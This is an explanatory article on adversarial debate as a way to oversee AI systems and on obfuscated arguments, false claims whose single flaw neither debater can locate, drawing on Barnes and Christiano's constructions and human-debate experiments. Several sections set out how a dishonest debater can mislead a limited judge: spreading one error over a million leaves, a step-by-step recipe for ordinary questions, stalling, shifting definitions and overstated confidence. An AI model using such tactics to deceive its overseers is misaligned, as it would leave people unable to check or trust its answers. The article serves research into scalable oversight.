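# Obfuscated arguments and the limits of adversarial debate as a way of favouring truth

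## How debate is supposed to favour the truth

Adversarial debate is a proposed way of supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question before a weaker judge, usually a person, and training rewards the one the judge picks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that the debater with the true answer would usually win. The main theoretical obstacle is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can locate with reasonable effort.

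Debate responds to a weakness in how developers train language models. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) points out that once a model's abilities exceed the raters', unreliable ratings may reward answers that merely look good. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect supervision to become harder as the gap in ability between a system and its overseer widens.

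Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a person can contribute to training. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block, and the robot can copy the demonstration. Few people could demonstrate a backflip in a strange robot body, but anyone can watch one and say whether it succeeded. Other tasks are harder to train for because a person cannot reliably judge even the finished product, which may contain a flaw too subtle to notice.

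*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on later theoretical work, gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State. Legislators voted for these laws without realising that a few key phrases gave him enormous power. If an AI system drafted the laws, expert lawyers would have to check every line of each training example to rate it reliably. The post instead suggests having an equally skilled opponent of Moses examine the same text.

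### The debate game

In the simplest version of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They may give the same answer, since nobody assigns them sides. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and might be told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. A system learns the game by playing against copies of itself, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go. After training, the developers can take the system's opening answer and skip the debate.

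In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) illustrate the game with a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a program that another programmer normally reviews before anyone adopts it. One debater writes the changes and the other reviews them. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder responds by tracing the function step by step to the value it should return. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library (code written by someone else that the program uses), and claims that the library does not behave as the coder assumes. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can now decide the debate by checking the version number, without having read or understood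 the pull request as a whole.

The full case for or against those changes would cover every function, input and library, but the debate followed only one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that debates can be short because most long arguments get their length from branching, and a debate follows only one branch. A debater who abandons one line of attack for another concedes the first. Refuting a single point is also enough to win, whereas in competitive debating between people, a speaker loses marks for leaving any of the opponent's points unanswered.

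Under these rules, the critic must also commit to a specific claim. In the version that Irving and colleagues describe, a critic disputing a mathematical proof thousands of pages long must name the *first* mistake in it. If that step is sound, the critic loses and cannot challenge a later one instead.

### Why a false claim should lose

Debate depends on the premise that, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others, though there is a simple logical reason to find it plausible.

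Suppose that a debater, Alice, defends a false claim that the judge cannot decide directly. She supports it with a decomposition, a set of smaller claims, or subclaims, that together are supposed to imply it. Because the main claim is false, either a subclaim is false or the subclaims do not imply it. Her opponent, Bob, points to the fault. Alice must then support the part he challenged, and her new argument must also contain a fault, for the same reason. Eventually the debaters reach a leaf, a claim simple enough for the judge to decide, and the leaf is false. Debate in which one subclaim at a time is argued further is called recursive debate.

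If Alice's claim is true and she has supported it honestly, Bob will reach a true leaf whichever subclaim he attacks. The honest side therefore has an advantage that does not depend on eloquence. Debate would then be an asymmetric tool, one that helps people defending true claims more than people defending false ones.

Theorists divide the hope that debate favours the truth into two guarantees, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest debater with a true claim can win whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a dishonest debater with a false claim cannot win if the opponent plays well. A protocol needs both, because a judge who accepted every claim would satisfy completeness and a judge who rejected every claim would satisfy soundness. Human judgement is noisy, so *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) states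 the guarantees as probabilities. The honest defender of a true claim must convince the judge with a probability above one half, and the defender of a false claim must succeed with a probability below one half. If there is a fixed gap between these probabilities, repeating the debate enough times and taking the majority verdict can make errors as rare as one likes.

The judge relies on Bob to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Irving and colleagues therefore require debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob is unable to refute. Having a model debate a copy of itself makes the two sides equally strong, but both copies may still be too weak to find the flaw.

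### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues use computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to work out how much such a judge could decide at best. They replace the human judge with a simple procedure and ask which questions it could settle from the debaters' arguments. The discussion below uses four terms from the theory.

A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. For a question 100 symbols long, a procedure whose steps equal the cube of the length takes a million steps, while one whose steps equal 2 to the power of the length takes about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to finish in practice. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for what is feasible, and write P for the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time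 procedure can solve.

*NP* is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a polynomial-time procedure can check. Filling in a very large sudoku grid may be extremely hard, but checking a completed grid is easy.

*MA* is a slight extension of NP. The efficient checker still receives a written proof, but may use random numbers and occasionally err. If the answer is "yes", some proof must convince the checker with a probability above two thirds. If the answer is "no", every proof must have a probability below one third of convincing the checker. The letters stand for Merlin, who supplies the proof, and Arthur, who checks it.

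*PSPACE* contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include playing perfectly in a version of Go with a limited number of turns, and counting exactly how many primes lie below an enormous bound. PSPACE contains P, NP and MA, and theorists generally believe it is far larger than all three, although nobody has proved it.

These classes correspond to different ways of using a judge. A polynomial-time judge working alone can settle the problems in P. With one adviser, who may present a proof, the judge can settle the problems in NP. When there is also an opponent and each side makes one statement, Alice wins if there is something she can say such that, for every possible reply by Bob, the judge accepts her claim. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to that condition. Irving and colleagues show that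 if the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play by the debaters produces the right answer.

Repeated halving shows how a weak judge can settle a claim that would take too long to check directly. Suppose Alice claims that a program, started from a known state and run for a million steps, ends in state Z. The judge has no time to run it, so the rules require Alice to also give the program's state after 500,000 steps. If Z is wrong, then either the midpoint state does not follow from the start, or Z does not follow from the midpoint state. Bob says which half he disputes. Alice then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and the disputed stretch shrinks to 250,000 steps, then 125,000. Because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 rounds reduce the dispute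 to a single step, which the judge can check by hand. A program of a trillion steps would need only about 40 rounds.

The same method works for counting primes. Alice states how many primes there are below some number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. Bob names the half for which her count is false, and they repeat the process on that half until one number remains. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way, then tests whether the last number is prime.

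More recent research puts the judge's workload even lower. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge must read. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out the value of every gate in a logic circuit, and Bob points to one gate where she made a mistake. For a circuit of a million gates, the bound is about 23 bits: 20 to read which gate Bob means and three to check it.

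Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies only and list several ways the model differs from real debates. The judge in the model is limited but makes no errors, whereas people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. The halving procedure also requires each step to have a definite outcome. If the steps involve chance, a dishonest Alice can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is very improbable.

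Amplification, a proposal related to debate, aims to build a strong overseer by splitting questions among many helpers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a scheme in which a person breaks a question that is too hard for them into subquestions, passes these to copies of the current AI system and combines the replies into an answer. The system then learns to imitate the answers that the person and the copies produce together, and copies of the improved system become the helpers for the next round. In amplification an independent copy answers each subquestion, whereas in debate the answers come from a debater with a position to defend. In theory both methods can solve the problems in PSPACE, which amplification does by splitting questions to a polynomial depth. In practice, debate has the advantage that the person does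 not need to think of the revealing subquestion, because the opposing debater has a strong incentive to find it.

### Debaters with unlimited computation

The PSPACE result requires optimal play, so the proof places no limit on the debaters' computation. That assumption hardly matters in the million-step example, since Bob can run the program himself and see where Alice's account goes wrong. But the theorem also covers problems whose solution takes exponentially many steps, such as counting the primes below 2²⁰⁰. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite would need something like 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take a machine performing a billion billion steps per second about 40,000 years. A real Alice could not work out the true count, and if she gave a false one, a real Bob could not work out which half of it to dispute.

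Nobody expected debaters of that kind to exist. According to *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 account of their experiments with human debaters, the hope was instead that a trained model might represent problems internally in clever ways, letting it solve questions that would take exponentially many steps to spell out for a person. It could then explain only the parts of its knowledge that the judge needed to see. Barnes and Christiano came to regard this hope as too optimistic. They argue that if the honest debater has limited computation, we can essentially trust only conclusions that it could verify with its own resources. For polynomial-time debaters, that reduces the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, the class in which someone writes out a proof and an efficient checker goes through it.

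A debater can know that a claim is false without knowing where its support fails. A debater with unlimited computation always knows both, because it can evaluate every subclaim. A bounded debater may have learned from long experience, or from some shortcut, that a conclusion is wrong, yet lack the computation to check the subclaims. Alice chooses those subclaims, so a dishonest Alice can look for ones that take a lot of computation to check. Suppose she hides a single bad step among a million and Bob cannot tell which half contains it. He can guess, but he has to guess correctly about 20 times in a row, so his chance of finding the bad step is roughly one in a million.

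## What an obfuscated argument is and how one is built

In the pull request debate, the reviewer could name a specific fault. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a coder, Alice, whose program fails in a way that neither she nor her reviewer, Bob, can readily identify. Bob may be sure the program is faulty because he has seen many like it go wrong, but if he cannot name the faulty line, he has no specific claim to put to the judge.

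Barnes and Christiano named this problem in December 2020. They define an obfuscated argument as one that both debaters know reaches a wrong conclusion, although only a few of its steps are flawed. The argument is so large that a simple search is unlikely to find a flawed step. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the debater opposing the argument can honestly say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

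Irving and others had noticed some years earlier that the best play in a debate might take more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano added that people debating in ordinary language could often create such situations on purpose, and that the resulting arguments seemed hard to tell from honest ones.

### The conditions in the definition

The number of flaws matters because Bob can find one by chance if there are many. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI system defending a statistical assumption in a piece of social science. The judge will accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 of them meet this standard. If fewer than half of the papers meet it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Even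 without knowing which claims are false, Bob will find a false one about 96 percent of the time if he checks ten of the 66 at random.

Alice does better by claiming less. If she claims that 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single false claim among the 50 is enough to overturn the majority. Bob would then find the flaw only one time in five with ten random checks, and would have to check all 50 to be sure. Her case is now a conjunctive argument, which fails if any step fails.

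A determined opponent could still check 50 papers, but the search becomes impractical when each step depends on further steps. If the standing of each paper depended on another bare majority of 50 out of 99, and so on for four levels, Alice's case would rest on 50⁴, or 6.25 million, claims at the lowest level. A single false claim among them would make the conclusion false.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers how obfuscated arguments affect the efficiency of recursive debate. Suppose that Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, and that each would take another 1,000 steps to spell out for a person, so the full version has a million. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, and Alice expands only that one, so the debaters handle about 2,000 steps. But this works only if Bob knows which step to pick. If he does not, he has to expand all 1,000 himself,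 which takes as much work as writing the argument out in full.

Bob may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is false, because experts know more than they can demonstrate, as Barnes and Christiano point out. An expert is often justified in being 90 percent confident of an answer. But the expert can much less often write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies the same confidence and that a layperson can check at every step. The expert may rely on concepts that the layperson lacks, and may trust them because of long experience rather than an argument from simpler principles. Alice can build her argument out of steps that do not correspond to these concepts, so that Bob's expertise does not help him find the mistake.

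Knowledge that a model picks up from its training data is particularly hard to defend step by step. Barnes gave an example in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast. Suppose a model relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout training. In a debate, the model could defend the rule by stating how well it did on each half of the data and letting its opponent challenge either figure. But an efficient model will not have kept a record of the rule's performance on each part of the data. A debater who exaggerated the rule's success could also give two figures, and an opponent who was sure that the total was too high might not know which half to dispute.

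### A false claim with only one false leaf

Barnes and Christiano show in formal logic how to spread a single error over as many leaves as one likes. Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She chooses some statement A that has about a 50 percent chance of being true, and makes two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

The arrow means "if ... then". Logicians count an "if ... then" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so any statement with a false first part counts as true. Alice's two claims, A and A ⇒ F, together imply F, and since F is false, one of them must be false. If A is true, the false claim is A ⇒ F; otherwise, it is A. Bob knows all this, but unless he can find out whether A is true, he has to guess which claim to dispute.

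Alice then splits each claim again. To defend A, she picks a statement B with an even chance of being true. To defend A ⇒ F, she picks another such statement, C. She now has four claims:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 together imply A, and claims 2.1 and 2.2 together imply A ⇒ F. The table lists every combination of truth values for A, B and C, with F false throughout.

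| A | B | C | (1.1) | (1.2) | (2.1) | (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | **false** | true |
| true | true | false | true | true | true | **false** |
| true | false | true | true | true | **false** | true |
| true | false | false | true | true | true | **false** |
| false | true | true | **false** | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | **false** | true | true | true |
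| false | false | true | true | **false** | true | true |
| false | false | false | true | **false** | true | true |

Every row contains exactly one false claim, and each of the four claims is false in two of the eight rows. If Bob thinks all eight rows are equally likely, he will give each claim a 25 percent chance of being the false one.

The formulas are easier to follow as an argument by cases. Claim 1.2 is logically equivalent to "if B is false, then A", so Alice is claiming both that A holds if B is true and that A holds if B is false. This is a valid way to prove A. If A is false, however, her claim about the case that actually applies is false, and her claim about the other case counts as true only because its condition is not met.

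Alice can split any claim in the same way. A true claim splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true claim and one false one. The number of leaves doubles at each level, but only one is false. After 20 levels there are 1,048,576 leaves, and a judge who checked 1,000 of them at random would have less than one chance in 1,000 of finding the false one. Bob, if he is honest, has to say that any particular leaf is about 99.9999 percent likely to be true. Alice says it is certainly true, and she is right about every leaf but one.

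Alice has to write only one new statement per level, or 20 in all, because the debate follows a single path through the tree. She also does not need to know more than Bob. She can choose statements that she cannot settle herself, and an opponent who is a copy of her probably cannot settle them either.

In Barnes and Christiano's construction, Bob has no idea which statements are true. He would do much better if he had some idea. To reach the false leaf, he has to be right about 20 statements in a row. If he were right about each one three quarters of the time, he would succeed in about one debate in 315. If he were right nine times out of ten, he would succeed in about one in eight. Even modest skill at this might become useful if two debaters were trained against each other many times.

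The logical example does not explain how the judge could decide a leaf. If A, B, C and the other statements were easy to check, Bob could check A, then whichever of B and C mattered, and follow the results down to the false leaf in 20 checks. If nobody could check any of them, the judge would generally be unable to decide the leaf either. Alice therefore needs a problem, such as factoring large numbers, where neither debater can settle the claims near the top of the tree but the claims at the bottom are easy to settle.

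### An example from factoring

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, which are extremely hard to recover from it. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The true answer is yes, but Alice argues for no, which means claiming that the number is prime.

Bob can show that she is wrong without finding a factor, because there are quick tests for whether a number is prime. One of the simplest uses a theorem of Fermat's. If *n* is an odd prime, 2 raised to the power *n* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. For example, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 fails the test and is not prime, but the calculation does not show that 91 is 7 × 13. A computer can run the same kind of test on a 617-digit number in a fraction of a second. As Barnes and Christiano present it, Bob's argument is that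 a certain lemma is true, that the lemma guarantees that any number that fails the test is composite (not prime), and that RSA-2048 fails the test.

Alice's argument also has two parts. She picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. She chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is equally likely to lie on either side. Bob knows that at least one of her claims is false, but not which. If he could reliably answer questions of this kind, he could factor the number by repeatedly halving the search range, which cryptographers rely on nobody being able to do. The smaller prime must lie below the square root of RSA-2048, which is just under 2¹⁰²⁴, so about 1,024 correct answers would find it.

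*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which Alice splits the range into many intervals and claims that none of them contains a prime factor. She can make these claims without effort, and at most two can be false, since there are only two factors. An honest debater would have to admit to not knowing whether any given interval contains one. The debaters can keep splitting an interval until it contains a single number, which the judge can test by division.

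Alice has turned an easy question into a huge number of hard ones, which is how Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe obfuscation in general. Bob would have to solve the hard questions to show where she went wrong, even though she did not have to solve any of them herself.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because the two sides' arguments look so different. The honest debater might be able to persuade the judge that checking the proof behind a primality test is much easier than factoring a large number. Alice should have been able to find any mistake in that proof, so her failure to find one counts in its favour, whereas Bob's failure to find a factor means very little. Judges could learn to recognise and reject arguments like Alice's. Barnes and Christiano meant the example as a simple illustration, and thought that obfuscated arguments about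 ordinary subjects would be harder to recognise.

### A recipe for ordinary questions

Barnes and Christiano give a general method for questions outside mathematics. Suppose a town closed its high street to cars, and Alice has to defend the false claim that the shops then took in more money. Both debaters are fairly sure the claim is false because they have read about hundreds of similar schemes, but neither has seen the shops' accounts.

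Alice looks for a related subclaim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if her answer is wrong. For example, she might choose "More people walked down the street after the closure." The subclaim must be substantial enough to help her if the judge accepts it, and must sound like something an honest debater would say. She then argues that more people walked down the street, and that if they did, the shops took more money. If the number of walkers rose, the second claim is false; otherwise, the first is.

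She repeats the process with each part. To show that more people walked down the street, she cites a count from the north end and claims that the north end was typical. To connect walkers with takings, she claims that people on foot spent as much per visit as drivers had, and that if they did, more walkers meant more money. Bob now has four claims that all sound reasonable. At least one must be false, but he has no particular reason to suspect one more than another.

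Bob can't tell which step to dispute, because the subclaim has about a 50 percent chance of being true when Alice's answer is wrong. If it were almost always false in that case, he would dispute it and usually be right, and if it were almost always true, he would dispute the link instead. In the logical construction, the claim B ⇒ A has the property Alice wants, because it is certain to be true if A is true and has an even chance of being true if A is false.

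According to Barnes and Christiano, after many repetitions Alice is either defending something true or has accumulated many relevant false claims that she is allowed to assume. Under their rules, both debaters had to answer each of her later questions as if her earlier answers were correct, so a false claim that Bob did not dispute became a premise for what followed. A false conclusion is easy to defend with enough false premises. Alice can follow the method without knowing whether her answer is true, so a debater could produce an obfuscated argument without intending to deceive anyone.

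It is less certain how often the method works. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but Barnes was more cautious in the interview with Filan. She said the team had written a number of these arguments and judged them by eye, but had not firmly established the result by experiment.

Alice may also be caught because facts about the world are connected. A reader commenting on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with factoring but may often be difficult elsewhere, and a lie about some subjects may soon lead to a contradiction. On the high street, for example, bus tickets, café receipts and parking records would all be evidence of the number of walkers. If Alice overstated that number, Bob might catch her when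 she had to account for the receipts.

A reply in the same discussion distinguishes a weaker form of obfuscation. If the task is to find the best design for something, Alice may offer the best she has found so far while knowing that more work would probably turn up a better one. Bob can often win such a dispute if he gets more computing time, because extra effort gradually improves his chances. Factoring is different because there is very little partial progress to make between having no factor and having one. The worst cases of obfuscation may require problems like this, and if so, it would be useful to know how many ordinary questions share this property.

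### Other tactics that can mislead a judge

Several familiar debating tricks also leave an honest opponent struggling, but for different reasons. The best known is the Gish gallop, named after the creationist debater Duane Gish, in which a speaker makes many weak claims faster than an opponent can answer them. The opponent may know exactly what is wrong with every claim but lack the time to say so. Recursive debate deals with this quite well, because Bob needs to refute only one claim to win. In an obfuscated argument, however, he does not know of any claim that he can refute.

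*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a different way of wasting an opponent's time. In its model, a long list of features describes the world completely, and both debaters can see the entire list. Each argument reveals the true value of one feature. The judge starts with the right expectations and revises them correctly, but will hear only a fixed number of arguments.

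Some questions in this model let a dishonest debater stall. Suppose a bridge is safe unless it has a very rare fault, and that an equally rare reinforcement makes the fault harmless. This bridge has both. At first the judge disregards the fault because it is so rare. When Alice reveals it, the judge's confidence in the bridge falls to zero, and Bob has to use his turn to reveal the reinforcement. If there are ten such pairs, Alice can use up ten of Bob's turns. Kovařík and Carey also describe a version in which Bob needs several arguments to answer one of hers.

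Everything Alice says about the bridge is true, and Bob always knows the right reply. He would win if the judge were more patient. Kovařík and Carey prove that debate in their model gives the right answer whenever each side has at least as many turns as there are features that matter. They leave lies out of the analysis because a debater has nothing to gain from a lie that her opponent can point out and the judge can test. An obfuscated argument is outside the model because it contains a false statement that Bob cannot point out.

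Shifting definitions can look more like obfuscation. Alice claims X, and claims that X implies her answer, but leaves X vague. If Bob disputes X, she says she meant something modest and easy to defend. If he disputes the implication, she says she meant something stronger. This is often called the motte-and-bailey fallacy. Barnes recalls a debate about melting ice in which one debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice together with an air bubble inside it. As in the logical construction, Alice has made two claims and Bob does not know which to dispute, but here he can say which is false once he knows what she means by X.

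Barnes and Christiano therefore proposed a form of cross-examination. The developers save a copy of each AI debater when it makes a statement. Later, Bob can ask Alice's saved copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air bubble. The copy does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. If it answers at random, Bob can ask several times and show the judge that the answers conflict. Cross-examination forces Alice to settle on one meaning, but it does not help with an obfuscated argument, in which every term may already be clear.

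In the remaining case, Alice knows about the flaw and hides it. Robert Moses, for instance, knew which phrases in his bills would give him power. A hidden flaw can be hard to expose in an unstructured debate, because Alice can change the subject or say that the real mistake is in Bob's argument. A judge who listens to two physicists accuse each other of an error may not know whom to believe. But the physicists know which accusation is sound, and Barnes described to Filan a rule that uses this. A debater may choose which part of the argument to examine next, but loses a small part of their score each time. If Bob knows where Alice's mistake is, he can do this several times and still come out ahead, because he gains more than he lost when the debate reaches the mistake. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds a mistake.

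The rule relies on the honest debater knowing where the flaw is. If Alice knows, Bob has a good chance of knowing too, since he is a copy of her. Barnes also envisaged debaters that share their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, which would make it harder for one to hide a plan from the other. Neither helps Bob against an obfuscated argument, because Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. If he accepts a penalty in order to choose a path through her million leaves, he will almost certainly end at a true one and be left with the penalty, just as a dishonest debater would after attacking a sound argument.

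## How the problem appeared in debates between people

The obfuscated argument came to light in debates between people. In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI used human experts as stand-ins for very capable AI systems and looked for rules that would make honesty their best strategy. In *Writeup*, their account of the first six months, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the task to hiring a physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has a reason to give lazy and incorrect ones. Rules that solved this problem for a physicist might also work for training an AI system.

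### The physics debates

The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but are easy to get wrong. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that same weight. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument could settle. It dropped a question about slinkies because none of the debaters could convincingly explain the toy's behaviour, even though videos showed it clearly.

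The team also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but settled on physics, partly because the judge would have to follow unfamiliar concepts, as a person supervising a very capable AI system would.

At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters in any form they liked. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, but the workers tended to rush. The results were unreliable even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters.

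Barnes and colleagues then aimed for judges to identify the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. Whenever the debates fell short, the team tried to work out which dishonest tactic was responsible and changed the rules to prevent it. The team did most of this testing internally.

Judges recruited through the online service Positly were often careless, so Barnes and Christiano introduced a short screening test. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The second condition excluded people who might have solved the problem without the debate. Another person, who knew no more physics than the judges and could not see the debate, answered the debaters' questions about what the puzzle's wording meant.

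### The dishonest tactics and the rules against them

In the early free-form debates, a dishonest debater could avoid the weak part of an argument. During a debate about a floating iceberg, for example, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections each side had answered.

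The team responded by making the debates more structured. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four claims, totalling at most 250 characters, and then objected to specific parts of each other's argument. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round. The judge awarded the whole debate to whoever won the last round, which concerned a narrow point.

Alice, the dishonest debater, could still mislead the judge with true claims that together suggested a false conclusion, because Bob had no false claim to dispute. The team therefore added a question to every round about which answer that round's claims best supported. Bob could choose to debate that question and explain why Alice's facts did not lead to her conclusion.

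The character limit also encouraged ambiguity, as with the iceberg and its air bubble. Cross-examination dealt with this in principle, but it required questioning a saved copy of the debater, which is impossible with people. Barnes and Christiano tried to reproduce the effect in two ways. In the first, if Alice's answer surprised Bob, the debaters could return to the point where she first used the ambiguous term, settle its meaning and continue from there. This needed some good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back. In the second, each debater had a teammate who read the debate only as far as the disputed statement and then answered questions about it. This gave debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they meant.

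Structured debates could also repeat themselves. When chance decided which debater chose the next topic, Alice could return to the same question every time her turn came, and the debate might never reach a claim the judge could decide. A small penalty for choosing a topic discouraged this, and if neither debater was willing to accept the penalty, the debate ended.

The last problem was that debaters could win by exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and Bob says so, while Alice says 99.99 percent. If the judge prefers whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, Alice wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead used a scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability each debater had given to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, over 100 such claims, Alice would gain about 2 points relative to Bob on the 98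 that turned out true and lose about 10.6 on the two that turned out false, so Bob does better on average by stating his real confidence.

Under one rule, debaters answered Alice's later questions as if her earlier answers were correct. This let them account for claims that depended on each other. For example, Bob might think that A and B were each 50 percent likely, but know that they could not both be true. If he gave only those two figures, he would seem to accept a 25 percent chance that both were true. Under the rule, he could say that A was 50 percent likely and that B had no chance of being true if A was.

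### A flaw the honest side could not find

*Writeup* includes an early example of a problem that none of these rules solved. Barnes was playing both sides in a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was confident that if no energy was lost, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. On the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that a flowing liquid has lower pressure where it moves faster. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure, so its water would go further. When she switched back to the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

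A judge might still have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on this, because the judge would then be comparing the overall strength of two long arguments. They wanted debates to be decided by one small claim, since they thought this was more likely to work in subjects that the judge did not understand. But under their rules at the time, the judge had to accept an argument if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

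The new rules helped an honest debater who knew where the flaw was, but Barnes did not know this in the pipe debate, so the right to choose the next topic would not have helped her.

Scoring the debaters' probabilities has a similar limitation. If one step in 1,000 is false and each debate ends at a random step, Alice's near-certainty will score slightly better than Bob's honest 99.9 percent in 999 debates out of 1,000. Bob makes up the difference only when the debate ends at the false step and the judge recognises that it is false.

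### The argument trees

Barnes and Christiano published examples of dishonest arguments about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They drew each as a tree, with the original question at the top and the supporting subquestions below it. Every question had an honest answer and a dishonest one. In one tree, the dishonest answer to the main question was "It speeds up". The dishonest debater answered yes to the two subquestions directly below, and those answers together were supposed to imply the main one.

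For a ball on a string that winds itself round a pole, the first subquestion might be whether the ball's angular momentum about the pole's centre stays the same, and the second whether, if so, the ball must move faster as the string gets shorter. The answer to the second is yes, but the answer to the first is no, because the string pulls towards the edge of the pole instead of its centre, and without friction the ball's speed does not change. A good physicist would soon notice this. In the published trees, however, further subquestions supported each answer, and near the top it was unclear which half contained the mistake. According to Barnes and Christiano, there seemed to be no easy way to find it except by checking every question.

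The judge had to study only part of a tree. Barnes explained in her 2021 interview with Filan that a judge saw a question with two competing answers, along with some subquestions and their answers, and had to say which main answer was better.

One reader of Barnes and Christiano's account examined the probabilities in the tree about the ball. The honest debater had spread doubt evenly over the parts of the argument, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false. Knowing physics had apparently not helped the debater locate the flaw.

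The trees for honest arguments were also large. Barnes and Christiano published two, each with around 30 questions even though they had expanded less than half of the tree. The debaters barely disagreed about the claims at the ends of the branches. In the largest disagreement, one gave a claim a probability of roughly 100 percent and the other gave it 96 percent. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

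The scoring rule explains why the judge had to be so confident. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9 percent chance of being true and the opponent gives it 96 percent. The honest debater scores only 0.04 points more than the opponent if the claim is true, but 3.7 points less if it is false. A judge trying to favour the debater with the better expected score should therefore choose the honest one only if the claim is at least 98.9 percent likely to be true. If the opponent says 99 percent instead, the threshold rises to 99.6 percent. A layperson could rarely tell whether a claim about forces on an iceberg was 98 or 99.6 percent likely to be true.

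An honest argument could also fail because the debater had planned it poorly. Another tree, about three icebergs, had more than 20 questions, but only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge. The honest debater would probably have lost on one of the other questions because they had not considered which Wikipedia passages would be available as evidence. To repair the argument, they would have had to go back and account for gravity and the upward push of water and air.

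### How strong the evidence is

These examples show that obfuscation is a plausible problem in ordinary argument, but not how common it is. Barnes and Christiano published no figure for how often obfuscated arguments defeated an honest debater or misled a judge. They had judged the arguments informally, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". If physicists new to the arguments could find the mistakes in an hour, the arguments would be difficult but not obfuscated. All the published trees also concerned physics, where a long chain of reasoning is a normal way to support an answer.

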